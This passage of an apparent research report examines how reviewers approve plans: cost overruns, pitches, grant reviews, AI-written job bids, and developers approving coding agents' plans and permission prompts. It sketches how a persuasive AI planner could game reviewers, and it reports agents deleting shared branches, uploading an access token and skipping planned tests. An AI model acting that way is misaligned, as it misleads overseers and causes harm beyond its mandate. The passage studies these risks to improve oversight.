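They also concern how people built things rather than how planners described them. An AI planner can easily give a one-off project 40 matching headings. Matching headings would not make the switch-over plan modular, because every part of it would still depend on the same untried tool. The staged plan does repeat one operation, so a successful move in dermatology is some evidence that the move in cardiology will work.

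The hospital's project belongs with the IT projects, whose overruns vary widely around an average of 73%. About 18% of them went more than 50% over budget. If all the others had finished exactly on budget, that 18% would have had to overrun by about 400% on average to produce the 73% figure. The head of IT should therefore worry more about the small chance of a very large overrun than about a typical one.

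### Error or strategy

Cost estimates can be too low because of random error, optimism or deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg thinks deliberate understatement best explains low estimates where political pressure is high. He argues that honest mistakes would make estimates too high about as often as too low, and that professionals would have learned from 70 years of overruns. He also cites interviews with British officials, planners and consultants. One planner said that planners often know the real cost but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that a high figure reduces the chance of national funding.

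The argument about honest mistakes does not account for selection. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved that projects chosen on unbiased but noisy forecasts will do worse than forecast on average, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. To see how large the effect could be, they took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in Sweden's national plan. They treated the estimated costs and benefits as the truth, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the highest resulting ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects' costs overran by about 15% on average with errors of about 30%, and by about 30% with errors of 50%. Both figures are within the range of 0 to 50% that 21 earlier studies had found.

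Selection also weakens the argument about learning, because it keeps producing overruns as long as estimates stay equally noisy. But selection doesn't easily explain why nine in ten projects overran. With the kind of errors in the simulation, average overruns of 15 to 30% would mean that only about two-thirds of the chosen projects went over budget.

The figure of nine in ten may not hold more widely. In the 2026 database, which covers many more types of project, only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51%) cost more than planned. The share would probably be higher if promoters of every kind routinely understated their costs. A minority of very large overruns raises the averages in that database a lot.

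In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) found a similar pattern in Swedish transport projects, which he followed from their first appearance in the national plan. By the time the projects were ready for construction, their estimated costs had risen by almost 60% on average, though for half of them the rise was 20% or less. After the final go-ahead, costs rose by only 4% on average. Whether Swedish projects have a serious overrun problem therefore depends on which approval the overrun is measured from.

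Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that some promoters may well mislead reviewers, and dispute only that overruns prove it. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) go further in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, arguing that the data behind the psychological explanation reflect flawed methods. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say that no evidence supports delusion and deception as the main causes. That claim seems too strong, since some planners admitted to holding back what they knew. But a few interviews can't show how much of the average overrun comes from such behaviour.

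In reply, *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier, 2018) criticizes studies that mix different starting points or leave out extreme cases. Leaving out extreme cases matters if a few disasters account for much of the average overrun, because a study that removes them as outliers will greatly understate that average.

Selection could also explain low estimates, besides error and strategy. Consultancies whose methods happen to produce low estimates will win more work, so methods could become more biased without anyone lying, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model of competing laboratories. Training an AI planner on approvals could produce the same bias much faster.

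### Correcting a planner's forecast

Flyvbjerg recommends *reference class forecasting*, predicting a project's outcome from the records of similar projects instead of from its own details. By his figures, a British rail project has an even chance of staying within budget if 40% is added to the promoter's cost estimate, and a 90% chance if 68% is added.

This makes budgets more realistic, but as Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, adding the same percentage to every project doesn't change which ones look best. Separate corrections for road and rail could change the choice between a road and a railway, but not between two railways. Without such corrections, reviewers who rank all projects together are also likely to pick too many from the types that are hardest to estimate, just as the head of IT did with drafts that used unfamiliar tools.

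A persuasive planner can undo the correction too. If reviewers add 40% to every estimate, a planner that first cuts its estimate by 29% ends up with its original figure. Reviewers would do better to start with what similar projects actually cost, for example per kilometre of track, and ask the planner to justify any difference. This is hardest for novel plans. Flyvbjerg accepts that similar cases are hard to find when the technology is new, and considers the method most useful for projects that are new to a place but use well-known technology.

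### When nobody uses the right to cancel

The Swedish government can drop a project at each of three stages as better information arrives. But according to Eliasson, it usually drops fewer than a handful of projects from each new version of the national plan, and often none, even if costs have risen. The first approval is in effect final, although reviewers know least at that point.

Eliasson gives several reasons. Voters resent losing a project more than they welcome an unnamed replacement, and towns may already have planned housing around it. Managers concentrate on getting the project built. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation is needed can demand expensive extras because they know the government won't abandon it. Promoters also have more reason to understate costs early if they expect no one to reconsider the project later.

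Sweden had no comparable group of projects that the government could not cancel, so the records can't show how much the government's unused right to cancel was worth. But they show that a plan that can formally be reversed may be almost irreversible in practice. A planner that learned from such approvals would concentrate on the first stage and describe the later stages as safeguards.

The hospital could protect itself by deciding in advance what would make it stop the migration. For instance, the contract could require a halt if more than two of the 500 dermatology records fail to match, unless the board votes to continue. Staff who want to continue would then have to make the case, rather than staff who want to stop.

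### Start-up pitches

Founders often present their plans to investors in person or on video. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) collected 1,139 videos that founders had made when applying to five American accelerators, programmes that invest a small fixed sum in young companies. Half the videos were no longer than 68 seconds. Hu and Ma used software to score the founders' facial expressions, voices and choice of words, then combined these scores into one measure of how positive the delivery was.

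Accelerators funded 12.3% of the start-ups whose pitches were in the most positive fifth and 6.1% of those whose pitches were in the least positive fifth. The relationship changed little after adjusting for founders' education and experience. Yet among start-ups that got funding, those with more positive pitches later hired fewer people and were less likely to raise more money or to survive.

Hu and Ma think investors demand more of founders who present flatly, so the flat presenters who get funding tend to have better companies. They don't think enthusiasm itself harms a business. One would expect funded flat presenters to have better companies if delivery added to the approval score without adding to actual value. But only about one in twelve applicants got accelerator funding, and nobody knows how the rejected companies would have done with the same money. The study was also too early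 to capture the rare, enormous successes that can make up for an investor's other losses.

To find out why delivery mattered, Hu and Ma ran an experiment in which 102 business students each watched ten pitches chosen at random from a pool of 62 and were paid more if they picked successful companies. The students rated a company's chance of surviving with investment about 2 percentage points higher when its pitch was one standard deviation more positive. Among companies that had received investment, the same difference in pitch went with an actual survival rate about 12 points lower. The students were also more likely to invest in positive founders than their own forecasts justified, so they seem to have liked the delivery for its own sake. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the effect on investment to mistaken beliefs and 18% to this preference.

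The students saw random pitches, but the founders had chosen their own style. Enthusiastic founders may therefore have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. A stronger test would have the same founder present the same business in two ways.

None of the six features varied in a controlled way, though a one-minute video leaves a lot of context unstated. The results may also transfer poorly to written plans, because the measure of delivery mostly reflects tone of voice. That measure correlated 0.91 with how excited founders sounded but only 0.06 with how warm their words were. Pitches with warmer wording still tended to get more funding, and those that talked more about the founders' own abilities tended to get less. An AI planner that presents by voice could adjust its tone and wording for each reviewer more easily than a founder, who has one voice and can record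 only a few attempts.

### Grant proposals

Grant reviewers provide better evidence on novelty and on distance from the reviewer's field. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues, reports an experiment on both. The researchers ran a grant competition for medical research at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. Each of the 142 evaluators scored 15 of the 150 proposals, giving 2,130 scores. The researchers measured novelty by checking how many of a proposal's pairs of subject terms had never appeared together in earlier publications, and intellectual distance by comparing the proposal's subject terms with those of the evaluator's own work.

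Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, so new plans don't always fool reviewers, who may distrust what they don't recognize. But in the study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated the AI research ideas as more novel and also expected too much of them. Reviewers may have found it easy to imagine those ideas working, since each was a new way of prompting a language model. A medical proposal that combines two unconnected subjects gives a reviewer less information to judge it by.

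If scores for novel proposals vary more, overrated ones can still reach the top of the list despite the lower average score. Without records of how the proposals would have turned out, the experiment can't show whether the lower scores were a mistake or sensible caution.

Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. This result is stronger than the one about novelty, because proposals were randomly assigned to near or distant evaluators, while novel proposals may have differed from the others in ways besides novelty. Distant evaluators may have missed weaknesses that specialists noticed, or specialists may have been too harsh on work they knew well.

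Danielle Li's 2017 paper *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* examined reviews at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, using later publications and citations to judge the quality of applications. Reviewers knew more about the quality of projects in their own area but were also more biased about them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Reviewers weren't assigned at random, and citations are an imperfect measure of value, but the results suggest that excluding specialists to avoid bias could make decisions worse.

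An AI planner could exploit both tendencies. If reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, it can describe a new method in familiar terms, which would hide the novelty that should prompt a closer look. If it can influence who reviews the plan, it would gain by asking for people from a neighbouring field. The hospital should therefore choose its own reviewers after the bids arrive, when it can see which specialists each plan needs.

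### Job bids before and after language models

A written proposal can be useful even to a reviewer who doesn't trust its claims, because writing takes effort. The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling explains how. Suppose good workers find it easier than bad ones to study a job and write a fitting application. Anyone could improve their chances by spending longer on it, but only the good workers find the extra effort worthwhile. Employers can then use the quality of the applications to tell which workers are good.

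Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. They used a language model to judge how closely each application for a coding job was tailored to the advertisement. Before language models were in wide use, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for workers who sent tailored applications, because those workers had put in more effort, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job successfully.

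After language models became widespread, employers were willing to pay much less for workers who tailored their applications to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the chosen worker would succeed. Among applications written with the hiring website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort on average.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing this signal affects a market by fitting a model to the earlier data and simulating the same market without written applications. In the simulation, wages fell by 5%, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when they could compete only on price.

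Employers in the simulation gained less than 1% overall, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers. They weren't fooled, because they knew they could no longer judge ability from an application. The approval gap can therefore stay at zero while reviewers make worse choices. This differs from the harm in the pitch study, where reviewers overrated what they saw.

The figures of 19% and 14% come from a model, not from hiring records. The simulation removes the signal completely and holds everything else fixed, including any help workers get from AI in doing the job. The model also infers ability from bids and effort.

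Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Their data covered 5 million applications for more than 100,000 jobs, and they measured tailoring by how many keywords an application shared with the advertisement. Workers wrote 17% of the applications with the tool, and employers couldn't tell which ones.

| Link with employers' decisions | Change after the tool's introduction |
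|---|---|
| Tailoring and being contacted by the employer | 51% weaker |
| Tailoring and receiving an offer | 79% weaker |
| Past reviews and being contacted by the employer | 5% stronger |

The tool made its users' applications much more tailored, especially for those who had previously written poor ones, and seems to have raised their chance of hearing from an employer from about 7% to between 10 and 11%. That estimate is uncertain, and the benefit faded after two months, possibly because employers had started to discount tailored applications.

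Access to the tool wasn't random, because it depended on which membership a worker paid for. Cui and colleagues allowed for this by comparing how outcomes changed over time for workers with and without access. But the table shows how the whole market changed after the tool appeared, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the tool may not have caused all of the changes.

In both studies, tailoring became much less informative. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired, which fits the simulation reasonably well, since hiring there fell by only 1.5%. But they couldn't observe whether employers chose less able workers. Past reviews may be a poor replacement for the lost signal. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation on the website, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying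 on reviews also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Most workers submitted the AI's draft with little or no change, but those who spent longer editing it were more likely to get an offer. Editing may have improved the applications, or workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them.

Of the six features, these studies are most relevant to unstated context and length, although neither study varied them directly. A bid with 60 detailed pages on the hospital's particular systems used to show that someone had spent weeks studying them. A language model can now write those pages in minutes from the invitation and the hospital's website. The detail may still be useful to a reviewer who checks it, but it no longer shows that the bidder has studied the systems.

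The hospital needs signals that are still hard to fake. One is a trial on its own 500 records, if hospital staff run the comparison. Another is a firm's acceptance of liability for lost data. Liability was also the safeguard that worked best in the experiments on services that buyers can't judge. A new firm with a sound tool could offer both, even without past customers to vouch for it.

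## How developers approve the plans and actions of coding agents

Programmers who use AI now approve or reject its proposals many times a day. A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for approval of a plan before it starts a task, and it can show a *permission prompt* before it runs a particular command, such as one that deletes a folder. Users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

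### What rejection rates can show

Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users look at plans more closely. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that they are better at telling good plans from bad ones. To know that, one would need to know how many of the plans and commands were flawed. Very different reviewers could produce the same rejection rates, as these invented figures show:

| Reviewer | Share of items flawed | Flawed items rejected | Sound items rejected | Overall rejection rate |
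|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges plans well | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% |
| Rejects plans at random | 40% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Judges commands well | 3% | 90% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Rejects commands at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

A rejection may also express a preference. A user might reject a sound plan because they would rather use a different library, or because the plan reminded them of something they forgot to ask for. Rejecting a plan takes little effort at that stage and often just means "try again".

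*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The most common type of user kept the same goal throughout and meticulously corrected the details. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' saved work, but people discard code for many reasons besides errors.

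A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the work is good. When agents wrote nearly all of a session's code, users kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% when people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say the higher acceptance could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. The agent-written code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for shared work, though the tasks may have differed and an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses.

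### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also ran a study with a planted error, which comes closer to measuring accuracy. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

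Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. The figures may overstate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

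Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Dividing a plan into many small approvals can weaken review. Suppose a coding agent moves a hospital's records using 60 commands, and the last one wipes the old database. If the head of IT has to approve every command, they see 59 harmless ones before the dangerous one. If they have to approve only the commands that nobody can undo, the dangerous one might be the second or third they see. Judging by the testers' results, that would raise the chance of catching it from about 5% to about 17%. That is still poor, so the hospital would also need another protection, such as a rule that nobody wipes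 the database until a second person has restored a copy of it.

A single command can be harder to judge than the stage of the plan it belongs to. For example, whether it is safe to delete a folder depends on what the folder contains and whether a later step needs it, and a permission prompt may show neither.

The study has other limits. Anthropic was arguing for an alternative, *auto mode*, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than programmers who were. They judged single commands, not plans. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

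Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Anthropic also acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The results describe how people typically respond to prompts, not how well a careful reviewer could do.

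### When the plan stands in for the work

Approving a plan can also affect how people check the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many put a lot of effort into planning. They drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show what they wanted.

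Afterwards, at least five of them judged the agent's output largely by the quality of its plan. One said that they "just look at the plan" and don't care what the agent does in between. This saves time because a plan is much shorter than the code, but it only works if the agent does what the plan says.

Coding agents often don't follow their plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by a coding agent, run with four language models, to fix real software bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and test the change. Nothing forced the agent to follow it. With three of the four models, the agent tended to skip writing the test that reproduces the bug, and in some attempts it went straight from reading the code to changing it and submitted the change untested.

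Liu and colleagues measured how closely each attempt followed its plan:

$$\text{compliance} = (\text{steps taken} \times \text{steps in order} \times \text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

The first term is the share of planned steps that the agent took, and the second is the share it took in the right order. The third falls below 1 if the agent adds kinds of step that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has taken two of the four planned steps and left out both tests, but its score is still (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63. As with rubrics, a total score can look respectable and still hide the most important omission.

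Compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average on a second, harder set of bugs. If this holds more widely, a plan is a poorer guide to what the agent will do when the task is difficult. With all four models, reminding the agent of the plan every five steps helped it fix more bugs.

Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Without a plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Much of that was chance, but in some cases the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test and then waste effort trying to pass it. The models were weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the plans were general instructions, not plans that a user had read and approved.

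Even an agent that follows every step of a plan makes choices that the plan doesn't mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should accept only answers that match exactly but also accepts similar ones, and still passes the existing tests. Developers who rely on those tests could miss the defect, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to treat passing tests as proof that code was correct.

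In the interviews, some developers trusted the agent more in areas they knew less about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, though both agents could have made the same error.

The interviews covered 17 people, which is enough to show that these habits exist but not how common they are or how many errors they let through. Most of the developers also gave their agents small tasks. The remedy for the hospital is to ask for the results of each promised check before the next stage begins, because an approved plan shows only that someone intended to do the check.

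### Which actions people can undo

Programmers can undo mistakes more easily than most people who approve plans, because *version control* software stores earlier versions of a project. They can compare an agent's edits with the previous version and restore it. For this reason, Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check.

Other actions are much harder to undo. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of work from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

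The same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. Resetting a project to its last saved version does no damage if the programmer has saved everything, but it destroys any unsaved work. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may reveal secrets that strangers copy before anyone takes it down. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which situation applies, so a plan that promises to "roll back if needed" should say what state staff will restore and who has tested the rollback.

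Undoing an agent's damage also takes work, and people disagree about how to do it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of written repair plans. After a malicious update, for instance, a plan might be to stop the harmful program and disconnect the computer, or to wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change every password and check the rest of the network. In 1,130 comparisons, people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were less thorough and gave less long-term protection. When two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

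As with any other plan, a persuasive planner could therefore win approval for a recovery plan that is fast and looks well aimed but leaves the cause in place. The preferences still had some use. Li and colleagues trained a small model on them and used it to choose among ten recovery plans for each of 50 damaged computer set-ups. People who saw what the agents actually did preferred the recoveries chosen this way to those of an unaided agent about 67% of the time. The unaided agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, often recovered slowly or unsafely.

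In one of the 50 tasks, an agent had posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It could delete the message and correct who had access, but colleagues would still know what they had read. Being able to reverse an action is also useful only if someone notices the harm, and the tasks didn't test this because they began after someone had noticed.

### Whether reversibility makes reviewers careless

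The earlier suggestion that reviewers relax when they can undo a plan's actions remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies showed people the same plan with and without a statement that it was reversible. Li and colleagues warn that good recovery tools could weaken the incentive to prevent harm, but they didn't test this.

Some working habits are consistent with the hypothesis. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave agents much more freedom on prototypes than on code that other systems relied on. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" when they only needed a demonstration. But prototypes are both low-stakes and easy to throw away. Either could be the reason, and checking prototypes less may also be sensible.

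If a change can be reversed, developers can review it at a later stage without weakening the review. InfoQ (2026) describes how engineers at the software company Rootly release every significant feature switched off, then turn it on for their own team, a handful of customers, 10% of customers and finally everyone. They regard this gradual release as the real review. They pay more attention to how much damage a change could do than to how many lines it contains. A fault like the missing allergies could still go unnoticed at every stage.

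A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same flawed plan, tell only one group that staff could undo it, and compare how many in each group found the flaw. They should record both approvals and flaws found, since reviewers might reasonably approve a reversible plan despite noticing a problem.

### Large changes and thorough review

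Code review provides the most evidence on length. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the shared code. The standard advice to keep pull requests short comes largely from an older study by the software company SmartBear at Cisco. The blog post *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* quotes the study as finding that reviewers reported the most defects per line in changes of under 200 lines, and that no review of more than 250 lines turned up more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines.

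Finding fewer defects per line in larger changes does not by itself show that reviewers miss more of them. A reviewer who finds 5 defects in 100 lines and 10 in 400 lines has found half as many per line in the larger change but twice as many in total. Working out how many the reviewer missed requires knowing how many there were, and large changes may contain more routine code with fewer mistakes in it.

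AI has made code changes larger, at least by some measures. Among companies that the analytics firm DX tracks, the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that pull requests at Salesforce regularly exceeded 1,000 lines, and that the time reviewers spent on the largest ones stopped rising and sometimes fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer really engaging with those changes. That is plausible, but they were presenting a tool built to solve the problem.

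*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. The last two columns cover only people who had worked as developers before AI tools became common.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
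| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows show that written descriptions have improved, while the people who submit them are less able to answer questions about the code. A good description is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its author understands the change. One interviewee said that reviewers must now check everything as if an intern had written it, because they can't tell how much of the work the author has looked at. This is a reason for the hospital to question bidders in person about their plans.

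The survey had a 9% response rate, and it recorded reviewers' impressions rather than counting missed defects. Reviewers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, possibly because the people with the most to review were the most likely to use it.

In popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review, and about 84% had none by a human, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 58% of accepted agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. Some people may have checked the work before submitting it, which these records wouldn't show. Reviews that do take place may be longer than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went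 through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that projects are less likely to accept larger changes by agents, even after adjusting for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. But rejection doesn't reliably indicate a defect. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, from duplicates, and from failed builds or tests. Findings also vary with the choice of data. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about size, acceptance and review effort.

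Length therefore seems to make review more tiring and approval less likely, but none of these records shows whether reviewers miss more flaws in large changes than in small ones. Splitting a 1,000-line change into twenty 50-line changes would bring each within the range the Cisco study recommends, but it would also require twenty approvals instead of one, which could tire the reviewer, as may have happened to Anthropic's testers. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed divided work into pieces they could test separately, which gives the reviewer something to check besides the text. Planting the same defects in one large change and in twenty small ones would show whether the benefit of splitting outweighs the harm from extra approvals.
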